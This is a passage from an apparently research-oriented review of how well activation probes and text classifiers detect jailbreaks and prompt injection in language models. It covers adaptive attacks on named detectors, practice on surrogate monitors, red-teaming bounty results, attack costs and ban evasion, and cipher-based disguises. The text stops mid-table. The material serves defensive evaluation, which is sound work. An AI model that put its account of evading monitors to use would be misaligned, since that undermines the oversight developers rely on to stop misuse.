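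Defenders also combine detectors that depend on different evidence. Malware authors can change how a program file looks without changing what the program does, but changing its behavior while still causing the intended harm is much harder. Saul and her colleagues therefore downloaded existing reports of what each program did in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and had a language model write detection rules from them. Their full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the file-based model, the rules, and the language model's own reading of the reports.

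| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| File contents, trained once | 6.4% | 0.10% |
| File contents, updated monthly | 4.2% | 0.08% |
| Behavioural rules alone | 5.8% | 1.60% |
| Trident | 3.6% | 0.03% |

The behavioural rules alone missed almost as many attacks as the file-based model and raised 16 times as many false alarms, so evidence that attackers find hard to change is not necessarily accurate. The vote did better on both counts, and Trident's F1 was as high at the end of the year as at the start. That stability may be partly misleading, because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and the language model, Gemini 3 Pro, could have learned about the later malware from text published since.

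A detector can also stay accurate for longer if it leaves doubtful cases undecided. In *Transcending Transcend*, ordinary classifiers became worse than random within a year. With a method that rejected unreliable predictions, F1 on the remaining cases stayed above 0.8 for two years. The rejection rates were sometimes high, and a person or another system has to handle the rejected cases. A cascade passes them to a second classifier, whose workload grows as the first stage ages.

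Secrecy is more controversial. Malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them, so defenders have good reason to limit feedback. Facebook went further and hid some of its responses to attacks. A suspected phishing account could still see its own messages, but the intended victims could not. Like Fable 5's hidden safeguard, hiding the response also prevents an honest user from noticing and reporting a mistake.

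Wagner and Soto thought designers should assume secrecy will fail, because the code of a popular detector will leak. Even without a leak, an attacker can learn from the detector's decisions. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* showed that an adversary can efficiently learn enough about certain hidden linear classifiers to defeat them, and confirmed this on real spam data. Secrecy can raise K, but a defence that depends on it may fail suddenly.

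### Did any of this raise attackers' costs?

Markets for fake accounts give some of the best evidence, because researchers can look up the prices. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, found that a thousand email accounts cost $5 to $8, while accounts verified with a phone number cost 10 to 100 times as much. Phone verification therefore raised costs, though even at the top of that range an account cost less than a dollar. The full paper, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, reports that criminals later found cheap supplies of phone numbers, which reduced the added cost.

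Disabling fraudulent Twitter accounts after they had been created had a large but brief effect. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, a 2013 study of 27 account sellers, reports that researchers and Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts. Of about 14,000 accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended. A buyer who got no replacements would have paid ten times the list price for each working account. Two weeks later, 54% of newly bought accounts were suspended on arrival, so each working account would have cost about 2.2 times the list price. List prices did not noticeably rise.

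When phishers disguised the text of their messages, Facebook added a defence based on the network addresses they used. The phishers then needed access to large networks of other people's computers. Stein and colleagues say the defence defeated that attack, but that similar ones happen all the time. They give no figures for the added burden on the attackers.

Defences in these cases raised attackers' costs, but attackers recovered part of the loss within weeks or months. Defenders also had to keep spending on new labels, new features and investigations. None of the studies measures both sides' spending, so they can't show who was winning.

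### How far the comparison holds for probes

Like Ptacek and Newsham's network monitor, a text classifier interprets the attacker's input separately from the target, so the two interpretations can differ. A probe uses the target model's own interpretation. If a strange input makes sense to the model, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to answer it. This is the strongest reason to expect probes to be harder to evade.

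But the activations can contain the information without it affecting the probe's score, because a probe responds only to patterns it learned from past examples. The monitor that Wagner and Soto studied was also well placed, inside the computer under attack, but it recorded only the order of system calls and ignored the details of each one. Tests on probes are needed to show whether they discard something equally important.

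A monitor of the exchange also cannot observe how someone later uses the reply, which is usually when a jailbreak causes harm. A criminal and a penetration tester can get the same reply from the same activations. An intrusion detector would have the same limitation if it could detect someone entering a system but never determine whether they were authorized.

Probes on a hosted model are also better protected than most host monitors. The user can send text but cannot run code on the machine that computes the score, much as in Garfinkel and Rosenblum's design. A developer can make the probe fail closed by releasing text only after the score arrives. Because the model runs centrally, an update can protect every user at once. These advantages disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone running the model can leave the probe out.

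Lowd and Meek's result applies less directly to a linear probe than to a spam filter, because the spammers in their study could choose the features that the filter measured. A user of a hosted model chooses words, which the model turns into activations that the user never sees. The user can still learn from which replies the system blocks, but each blocked attempt also gives the developer evidence.

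### Rewording, labels and motives

Language gives attackers more freedom than most earlier targets did. A person can word the same request in countless ways, and a capable model will understand most of them, whereas a changed program still has to run. In the Gemini study, automatically rewriting each attack once made the selected probe miss far more attacks, although the model's replies were still harmful. The rewriting took little effort and removed nothing essential from the attacks, so K and w, as defined above, were both small.

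The reply is harder to disguise than the prompt without making it less useful, because it has to contain the help that the attacker wants. The reply is most like a malicious program's behaviour, while the prompt is more like the file's appearance. The history of malware detection is therefore a reason to prefer monitors that cover the reply over those that, like the Gemini probes, cover only the prompt. This argument supports output and exchange classifiers as much as probes, and it is weaker when an attacker can get the help in small pieces that each look harmless.

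Labels are a problem in both fields, but a bigger one for misuse. Haque and colleagues labelled an Android app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did. They discarded apps with one to three flags, so even these malware labels were a kind of vote that left out the hardest cases. *Deep Entity Classification*, which describes a Facebook system for finding abusive accounts, also names the shortage of reliable labels as a main difficulty. When a user asks a model a chemistry question, there may be no fact in the exchange that settles whether it is misuse, and reviewers have to apply a policy on which experts could disagree. Retraining on uncertain labels can repeat the old detector's mistakes, so the quick updates that helped against malware may help less against misuse.

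Defenders against spam also had help from millions of users. Stein and his co-authors count user reports as one of their two advantages over attackers, the other being their view of activity across the whole site. People who receive spam can report it, but in a successful jailbreak the only user is the attacker, who has no reason to report it. A jailbreak could therefore work for much longer than a spam campaign before the developer learns of it, which makes n larger.

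The economics differ most for the gravest misuse. Spammers and account sellers work on small margins, so a defence that adds a few cents per account can drive some of them out. The same should apply to many criminals who want help with fraud or ransomware. But someone trying to build a biological weapon may need only a few good answers and value them at far more than it would cost to find a jailbreak. Making the search harder would stop such a person only if it required more skill or time than they have, or took long enough for the developer to notice them.

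## How well do probes hold up against attackers who adapt?

An attacker who can inspect both a model and its probe can usually get past the probe. In tests on small open models, such attackers cut the detection rates of several activation-based detectors to nearly zero. An attacker who can only send messages to a hosted model has a much harder task. Anthropic's red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against a system that combines a probe with a text classifier, and found one serious breach. These tests also used different systems, so the attackers' level of access may not explain the whole gap.

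### What the attacker has to work with

| Access | What the attacker can use | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks | Prompts that other people have shared | Any model |
| Refusals as feedback | Which requests the system blocks | A closed model behind a company's service |
| Surrogate monitor | A copy or imitation of the monitor, for private practice | A service that uses a public monitor or hosts an open model |
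| Full access | The weights of both the model and the probe | An open model whose probe is also public |

Tehabsim and colleagues limited their attackers to published jailbreaks. With false positives limited to 1%, their detectors still missed most attacks on average, so an attacker does not always need to adapt. The disguised prompts in the Gemini study also involved little adaptation to the probe, since nobody used its decisions to write them.

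Someone using a closed model through a company's service also gets feedback from refusals, but often can't tell whether the model refused or a monitor stepped in. The difference matters because Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, call an attack adaptive only if its maker used the output of the monitor or of a similar one, so an attack refined only against the model's own refusals does not count.

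A company can withhold feedback from attackers by flagging misuse silently. Attackers then can't tell which attempts went unnoticed, so practice doesn't improve their chance of evading the monitor on each attempt. But a silent monitor lets the harmful reply through, so it is better for investigating and banning attackers later than for preventing the gravest misuse.

An attacker with a surrogate monitor can practise against it without raising flags for the company to investigate. Several widely used text classifiers are public, so an attacker can download an exact copy of one. A probe on a closed model is harder to imitate, because it reads activations that only the company can compute.

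The assumption that attackers have full access to both the model and the probe is most realistic for open models. But anyone who runs an open model can leave the probe out, so evasion matters only when a company hosts the model and adds its own probe. The attacker then knows the model's weights but has to guess the probe's weights. A test with full access is therefore a worst case for nearly every real service. A detector that passes should also do well against attackers who know less, but a detector may still be useful on a closed model even if it fails.

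### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

In 2024, Bailey and others showed in *Obfuscated Activations* that attackers could bypass leading defences that read activations. According to Kramár and colleagues, Nasr and others argued in 2025 that greatly reducing the success of adaptive attacks is extremely challenging, if not impossible. Several papers from 2026 attack particular detectors, often including the one they propose.

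*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examines JBShield, a detector that looks for two signals in the activations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreak techniques. JBShield's developers had reported that one kind of adaptive attack never succeeded against it on Llama-3 8B. Derya and Sunar couldn't find the code for that test or a detailed description of the attack, so they designed their own attack, with full access to the model and the detector.

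In the best of five configurations, 53.4% of the attacks both produced harmful replies and escaped detection. The average across the five was 46.2%. These rates leave out requests for which the search found no candidate attack. If those count as failures, the best configuration succeeded on 47 of 100 requests. Recalibrating JBShield on different amounts of data left the success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%. JBShield also has a component that steers the model towards refusal, and with that component in use, the best configuration still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

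Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector that compares a prompt's activations at three layers with those of typical harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones, and flags prompts that resemble neither. With a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, it caught all 164 attacks they had developed against JBShield. When they attacked the new detector directly, again with full access, 7 of 100 attempts succeeded (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%), and the average search took 13 times as much computation.

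The 13-fold figure is the increase in computation per attempt. Because far fewer attempts succeeded, the computation per successful attack rose more, by roughly a hundredfold on the published averages. Most searches ran close to their limit of 600 steps, so longer searches might find more attacks, but probably not many more, because the successful searches took only 181 steps on average.

This improvement was measured on only one 8-billion-parameter model and at a loose threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the new detector caught 81% of the attacks aimed at JBShield, compared with all of them at the looser threshold. Derya and Sunar give no result at 1% for attacks aimed at the new detector itself. The new detector also missed 42% of the jailbreaks from PAIR, a published method in which a language model rewrites the request in natural language, while JBShield missed 23%. An attacker facing the new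 detector might therefore do better with PAIR than with a demanding search designed to beat it.

### Full access to other detectors

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, tested it and four other detectors against attackers with full access. HSF, a small neural network trained on activations from the model's last layer, is the closest of the five to an ordinary probe. SaP draws a boundary around safe activations at one layer. The researchers set the thresholds to target an FPR of 5%.

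| Detector | Llama-2: ordinary attacks caught | Llama-2: adaptive attacks caught | Llama-2: harmful and undetected | Vicuna: adaptive attacks caught | Vicuna: harmful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

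The results leave little doubt that an attacker with full access can defeat the first four detectors. The "harmful and undetected" columns are estimates, because Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of attacks that succeed against the model by the share that the detector misses, which is correct only if the two are independent. On Llama-2, 72% of the attacks on MTK succeeded against the model and MTK missed 24%. The share that both succeeded and went undetected could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

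MTK's own result is weaker evidence of robustness. Its score depends on rankings, which change in jumps, so the attackers had to optimise against an approximation of it, while they could optimise against the other detectors' scores directly. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs to classifiers, warns that a defence can look robust only because the attack could not optimise against it. MTK's results show signs of this. When the attackers gave more weight to evading MTK, detection moved up and down between 71% and 95% instead of falling steadily.

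The sample may also have been small. Zhang and colleagues describe a test set with 500 attacks, but all nine detection rates they list for their main attack on MTK match multiples of 1/21 rounded to two decimal places. If each rate comes from 21 prompts, 76% means that 16 were detected, and the true rate could be from 53% to 92%. They also set the threshold on Dolly prompts, which made it too low for real users' traffic, so 76% probably overestimates the detection rate in live use.

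Probes for prompt injection show a similar drop. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, trained a probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. At an FPR of 5%, it caught every injection in their test, but only 48% when an attacker with full access targeted it. A public text classifier caught 62.5% of the original attacks and 60% of the new ones. The attacker had not tried to fool the text classifier, so this does not show that reading text is safer. Wen and colleagues conclude that their probe is a useful extra signal but not a defence to rely on alone.

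*BASIS* (2026) describes a defence with two probes, one to detect injections and one to predict whether the model will follow them. Against ordinary attacks, the second probe caught 94% of the injections that would have worked, and 0.6% of all attacks got through. In the hardest adaptive test, the second probe's detection rate fell to 73%, and 24% of attacks got through.

Most of that 40-fold increase came from the attacks becoming better at controlling the model. In the ordinary test, 50 of 500 attacks would have worked without the probes, and the defence missed 3 of them. The published rates for the adaptive test imply that 45 of 50 attacks would have worked and that the defence missed 12. The attacks had become nine times as likely to control the model, while the miss rate among working attacks rose from 6% to 27%. The defence blocked every attack in the other adaptive tests, which also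 used 50 samples each.

### Practising on a copy

Aremu and colleagues tested attackers who knew how a monitor worked and could build or download a similar one, but received no feedback from the monitor in use. They compared an ordinary probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with two public text classifiers. At a false positive rate of 1%, attackers who practised on similar monitors evaded each of the three at least 79% of the time. A new design that relies on a secret key more than halved that evasion rate.

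This probe was weak before anyone targeted it, so the 79% is less alarming for probes in general. It missed between 33% and 86% of harmful replies across four kinds of non-adaptive jailbreak. The test also assumes that the attacker has an exact copy of an ordinary monitor. That is realistic for a public text classifier, but the probe on a closed model would be very hard to copy.

### Anthropic's red-teaming record

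Anthropic's tests more closely match the position of a real attacker on a closed model. They follow a protocol that Sharma and colleagues developed for the first Constitutional Classifiers, in which a bug-bounty programme pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, participants sent requests to the guarded model and tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

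Language models graded each reply against a list of key details drawn from an unguarded model's answers. A reply passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. A serious breach was a single attack strategy that produced passing replies to at least six of the eight questions.

The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of breaches is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k is e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!. For the probe system, k is 1. The lower limit is the λ at which one or more breaches would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the λ at which one or fewer would:

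1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.025

e^(−λ) (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ = 5.6

Dividing both limits by 198,000 attempts gives the interval in the last row.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
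| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

All four intervals overlap, but this does not rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the oldest system and the probe system had the same true breach rate, the probe system would have had at most one of the two systems' 14 combined breaches about 15% of the time. With twice as many attempts and one more breach, that probability would have been about 5%. The probe system is probably better than the oldest system, but the evidence is weak.

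There is even less evidence that the probe itself made the system harder to break. If the probe system and the cascade of two text classifiers had equal true rates, a result at least this good for the probe system would occur about half the time. The record does suggest that Anthropic could replace the first text classifier with a probe, at an eighth of the computation, without an obvious loss of robustness.

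The intervals also don't account for differences between the campaigns, which tested systems guarding different models. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones with their grading lists for practice, and increased the rewards for universal attacks. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low counts for the newer systems somewhat more impressive. But one person's attempts are not independent, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

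To leave out people who were not really red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues counted requests as attempts only if they came from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A system that refuses more requests will therefore have more users above that line, more counted attempts and a lower apparent breach rate.

The single breach of the probe system got answers to six or seven of the questions, since no strategy passed on all eight. No strategy in the bounty programme passed on all eight against the cascade of text classifiers either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attackers could do. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for testing various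 versions of the system, but report no separate expert result for the version with the probe.

### What an attack costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the probe system. The red-teamers breached it once in that time, which is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per breach. The successful attacker reported spending 30 hours, but counting only those hours would ignore the time spent by everyone who failed.

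These estimates of effort are rough. For the original classifiers, Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the total on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports, and they warn that this adjustment could have made it too high.

Successful attacks on the older systems took similar amounts of time. Four attacks on the separate classifiers succeeded on all eight questions and took 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and serious breaches of the text cascade took 33 hours on average. So a skilled person who succeeds tends to need between most of a working week and a few weeks.

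The rewards limit what these tests can show about richer attackers. Even if the one serious breach of the probe system had earned the full $35,000, that would have been about $20 per hour worked across the whole group. Participants could also earn money for smaller breaches, but a government or well-funded criminal group could pay specialists far more and keep them working longer.

Account bans would add a cost that participants in the bounty programme didn't face, since they could keep trying after many refusals. The group averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that they automated much of the work. At that pace, the successful attacker would have made about 3,400 attempts in 30 hours. If the monitor flagged half of them and the developer banned every account at its sixth flag, the attacker would have gone through about 285 accounts, which would cost $5,700 at an assumed $20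 each.

A well-funded group could afford that, although it would also have to prevent the developer from linking 285 accounts that all send similar requests.

An attack can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two disguises that had beaten the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The first disguise left about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about 15%.

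This lost ability is w in the cost rule for spam. A large w may protect against some misuse, because an attacker might get better answers from a weaker open model that has no monitor. But w varied widely between two disguises, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others with a smaller w.

### What a fair adaptive test requires

Testers should give the attacker the access a real one would have, and then test the worst case, in which the attacker has full access. In both tests, the attacker must target the detector itself. *Learning to Verify* requires the same when testing detectors for classifiers, and asks researchers to report how often the attacks succeed, so that a weak attack does not make a detector look strong.

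An attack should count as successful only if it both gets harmful help and escapes detection. Researchers should count these cases directly, as Derya and Sunar did, because multiplying the average rates of the two outcomes can hide how they are related. They should also report how many attacks would have worked with no monitor. Without that number, readers could not tell that most of the increase in *BASIS* came from stronger attacks on the model.

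A test against adaptive attackers has to use a threshold that a developer could use in practice. Most of the detectors above were tested against such attackers at an FPR of about 5%, a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flags. A lower FPR would make evasion easier. The same test should include ordinary jailbreaks, since a detector can resist an extensive search and still miss a publicly known attack.

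A low attack success rate means little unless readers know how hard the attackers tried. Testers should report the hours spent, the number of attempts and the attackers' skill, and check whether the success rate was still rising when testing stopped. They should attack the complete system that users interact with, not just the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier worked perfectly.

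Other researchers also need the evaluation code. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe that reads activations at the start of a reply, and reported tests on seven models, including some against attackers who knew about the probe. In November 2026, Mitra added a note to the paper saying that errors in the evaluation code had left its experimental results unsupported. The paper had confidence intervals for its main results and a second method of grading the replies, but neither could correct for faulty code.

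## Does reading activations give a lasting advantage over reading text?

Probes should keep their advantage of needing little compute, because it doesn't depend on what attackers do. Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from text classifiers, so the two work better together than either does alone, at least on fixed sets of attacks. The evidence that probes resist adaptive attackers is much weaker. In a study that used the same kind of adaptive attack on both, attackers evaded an ordinary probe at least as often as they evaded two text classifiers. These attackers had the model's weights, so they could train a similar probe to practise on.

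### Cost

A probe adds thousands of times less computation per token than a small text classifier, and attackers cannot change that by rewording their requests. This advantage will last as long as developers run the main model themselves.

Text classifiers are easier to reuse across models, as Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, so upkeep offsets part of the advantage of reading activations. A company with ten models might need one text classifier or ten probes, one for each model. Fitting the probes takes little computation, but someone has to test each one and set its threshold.

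### Do activations contain anything that the text lacks?

In a strict sense they don't. A model computes its activations from the text and its weights, so for a given model the activations are a function of the text. Let Y be whether an exchange is misuse, X its full text and A the activations. The data-processing inequality from information theory then gives:

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal text classifier could therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text classifiers are usually much smaller than the main model and must interpret the text from scratch, whereas a probe uses the main model's interpretation. This saved work is the probe's advantage, and a developer can reduce that advantage by paying for a stronger text classifier.

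Reading activations instead of text should help most with disguised requests, because the activations must contain whatever the model needs to answer them, even when the wording looks innocent. This is the main argument for a lasting advantage.

Wen and colleagues found some support for a lasting advantage from reading activations in their work on prompt injection. A probe on the first layer of a 36-layer model caught only 13% of injections written in one simple disguise. A probe on layer 24 caught all of them, along with all the injections in four other disguises. Layer 24 reflects more of the text's meaning than the first layer, which still mostly reflects spelling.

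Ciphers are a harder test. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who teach a model a cipher through a company's fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on a customer's examples. The key is then in the model's weights, which a text classifier can't access. The researchers trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B and compared it with three other monitors. The table shows the share of enciphered harmful requests that each monitor caught.

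| Monitor | Four ciphers used in the probe's training | Three new ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 97% to 99% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet, prompted to watch for ciphers | 46% to 100% | 81% to 100% |
| The fine-tuned model, prompted to judge the request | 87% to 100% | 89% to 99.7% |

These results are less conclusive than they look, because the test included no harmless enciphered messages. A monitor that flagged every enciphered message would have scored 100%. The prompted Claude model caught every request in five of the seven ciphers. The probe's lead came from the other two, which disguise a message as ordinary-looking text. Claude caught 46% of the requests in one and 81% in the other, while the probe caught at least 99% in both.

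Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text did not detect enciphered requests well, but that detection improved greatly once the training data included even one family of ciphers. The activations probably did represent the meaning of enciphered requests, but not in the same way as plain ones, so a probe trained only on plain text could not recognise it. They did not test attackers who adapted to the probe.

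### Do jailbreaks leave a stable trace?

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) summarised activations from eight models as 20 underlying patterns and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in every model. They conclude that adversarial intent leaves "stable latent-space signatures", meaning patterns in the activations that recur from model to model.

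They also used the classifier to choose which layers the model would skip while answering. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. They counted a garbled answer to a jailbreak as a success, so many of the 78 may have been garbled answers.

The signatures are stable across models, but this does not show that they are stable against attackers. Most of the jailbreaks shared one general style, telling the model to play a character or ignore its rules, and none came from an automated search. The classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt in early layers, even in models that had never learned to refuse anything. Both facts suggest that it detected how jailbreaks are written, which an attacker can change.

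### Understanding a request without marking it as harmful

The model has to represent what a user wants, but not necessarily that the request is harmful. A jailbreak may work because the model treats a dangerous question as a legitimate one. The activations would still contain the details of the question, but the pattern that the probe associates with harm could be weak or missing. The probe would then fail on the same inputs as the model's refusal training.

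A probe may also never have learned to recognize harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one set of harmless instructions and one set of harmful questions for each classifier. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same sets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful questions in two other sets. Classifiers trained on larger models did no better.

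Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each question with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. When a language model reworded the same questions, the classifiers flagged at most 17%, because they had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. A method that only counts words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the original test, so that test required little understanding.

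This is strong evidence against probes trained on one harmless and one harmful dataset, but weaker evidence against probes in general. The two datasets came from different sources and differed in style, which gave the classifiers a shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath removed most of a similar shortcut in familiar applications by adding matched harmless examples, although they warn that their probe may have learned to recognise attackers' account names that recur in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues report the word-counting method's accuracy only on familiar data, so their results don't show whether it would have matched the probes on new datasets.

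The activations contain more of a disguised request's meaning than a small text classifier is likely to recover, but a probe learns to use that meaning only if no easier pattern in its training data fits the labels. The selected Gemini probe had far better training data than Wang and colleagues used, and it still missed 42% of reworded attacks.

### Do probes and text classifiers make different mistakes?

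The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues scored the same jailbreak attempts with a probe and two text classifiers, then measured how similarly each pair of monitors ranked them. The rankings from the probe and the larger text classifier were less similar than those from the two text classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

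A short calculation shows why agreement matters. Return to the model in which scores follow normal distributions, and suppose that attacks score d standard deviations higher than harmless exchanges on each of two monitors. Let ρ be the correlation between the two monitors' scores, both among attacks and among harmless exchanges. For the average of the two scores, the separation is:

d_average = d · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

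Suppose each monitor alone misses 10% of attacks at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, which corresponds to d = 4.37.

| Correlation between the monitors | Attacks missed by the average |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

A second monitor that is as accurate as the first is very valuable unless it ranks exchanges the same way, in which case it adds almost nothing.

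Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight in each average using the same attacks they tested it on. This probably inflated the results only a little, because equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier. A more serious uncertainty is why the probe and the text classifiers made different mistakes. The probe read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, while the text classifiers were smaller models, so perhaps any monitor based on a different model would have complemented the larger classifier equally well. A comparison with a text classifier from another family of models would help settle this.

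Two monitors that miss different attacks in a fixed set may still miss the same ones when an attacker adapts. The adaptive test by Wen and colleagues is encouraging, because the attack that halved their probe's detection rate, to 48%, left a text classifier's almost unchanged at 60%. A system that flagged anything either monitor flagged would have caught at least 60% of the new attacks, and about 79% if the two monitors' misses were independent. Its FPR could have been as high as 10%, since each monitor's was 5%.

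But an attacker facing both monitors would look for an attack that evades both. The monitors' different mistakes make that search harder, but the result is weak evidence of how much harder, and nobody has measured this well.

### A probe with a secret key

Activation watermarking, a secret-key design by Aremu and colleagues, does not depend on keeping the method secret. The developer uses a secret key to draw a random direction in activation space for each of several layers. The developer then fine-tunes the model so that the activations of harmful replies point along those directions and those of harmless replies point away from them. A penalty during training keeps the model's answers close to the original ones.

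To score a reply, the monitor takes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the secret direction, and adds it up over the chosen layers to get cₜ. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is a weighted average over the reply:

score = Σₜ wₜ cₜ / Σₜ wₜ

The weights wₜ rise from the start of the reply to the end, because harmful content usually becomes more explicit as a reply goes on.

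An ordinary probe uses a direction that already exists in the model, so anyone with the weights can find a similar one. An attacker can't find a random direction used as a key this way, and guessing reveals almost nothing about it, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

The attackers knew everything about the method except the key, but could not query the real monitor. They practised instead on a smaller relative of one of the text classifiers, an independently trained probe, or a watermark monitor with a different key. The table gives the share of harmful replies that escaped detection at an FPR of 1%. The middle column gives the results for the same automated attack without any practice against a monitor.

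| Monitor | Evasion without practice | Evasion after practice on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Probe with secret key | 68% | 37% |

Practice helped attackers only against the ordinary probe. Aremu and colleagues explain that any retrained probe ends up using much the same direction. An attack that evades one probe therefore tends to evade the next.

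The 37% overstates what the key achieves, because attackers evaded the keyed monitor more often when they didn't practise. A sensible attacker would use whichever approach works better against each monitor, and would evade the ordinary probe 93% of the time, the text classifiers 90% and 88%, and the keyed monitor 68%. This comparison is rough because the two columns use differently selected prompts. By this measure, the keyed monitor is still the best of the four, but by a smaller margin, and the ordinary probe is no better than the text classifiers.

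The 37% is also an average over pairs of keys, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. Aremu and colleagues also tried a stronger attacker, who used a candidate only if it evaded four keys. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates passed, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 61%) then evaded a fifth key, so practising on more keys had no clear benefit. The researchers also give an overall success rate of 0.6%, but that includes the 984 rejected candidates, which took only computation to test and which the developer would never have seen.

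Even moderate detection can be useful when misuse takes many replies. If ten harmful replies each evaded the monitor independently, all ten would evade it 48% of the time at an evasion rate of 93%, 2% of the time at 68%, and about once in 20,000 times at 37%. But replies from one attack are not independent, because a disguise that evades the monitor once will probably do so again.

The results without practice show another problem with AUROC. The ordinary probe matched or beat both text classifiers on AUROC for all four kinds of jailbreak, but at an FPR of 1%, Qwen3Guard missed fewer harmful replies than the probe on two of them. When the request was disguised by translation into other languages, Qwen3Guard missed 39% of harmful replies and the probe missed 62%.

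The developer can also assign a separate direction to each policy. In one test, the model had memorised a secret for each of 20 invented people. When a reply revealed a secret, the monitor identified whose it was 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Unlike an ordinary probe, watermarking changes the model. Its scores fell by 2.2 points on a coding test and 1.7 on school mathematics, and barely changed on two broader tests. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about a monitor that blocks replies and so gives the attacker feedback.

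### Retraining as attacks change

If attackers can soon adapt to a monitor, its value depends on how quickly the developer can update it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this for a text classifier in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, ordered by date. The share of jailbreaks missed by a classifier trained on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

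They then retrained the classifier every week on its own labels for that week's prompts, without any human checking. At an FPR of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the classifier that was not retrained. Retraining on human labels for every prompt also caught 99.7%. Self-labelling worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones, so the classifier usually labelled them correctly.

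It worked less well for designs closer to a probe. Piet and colleagues froze the language model's weights and trained only a small classifier on top. The table gives detection rates at an FPR of 1%.

| Detector | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
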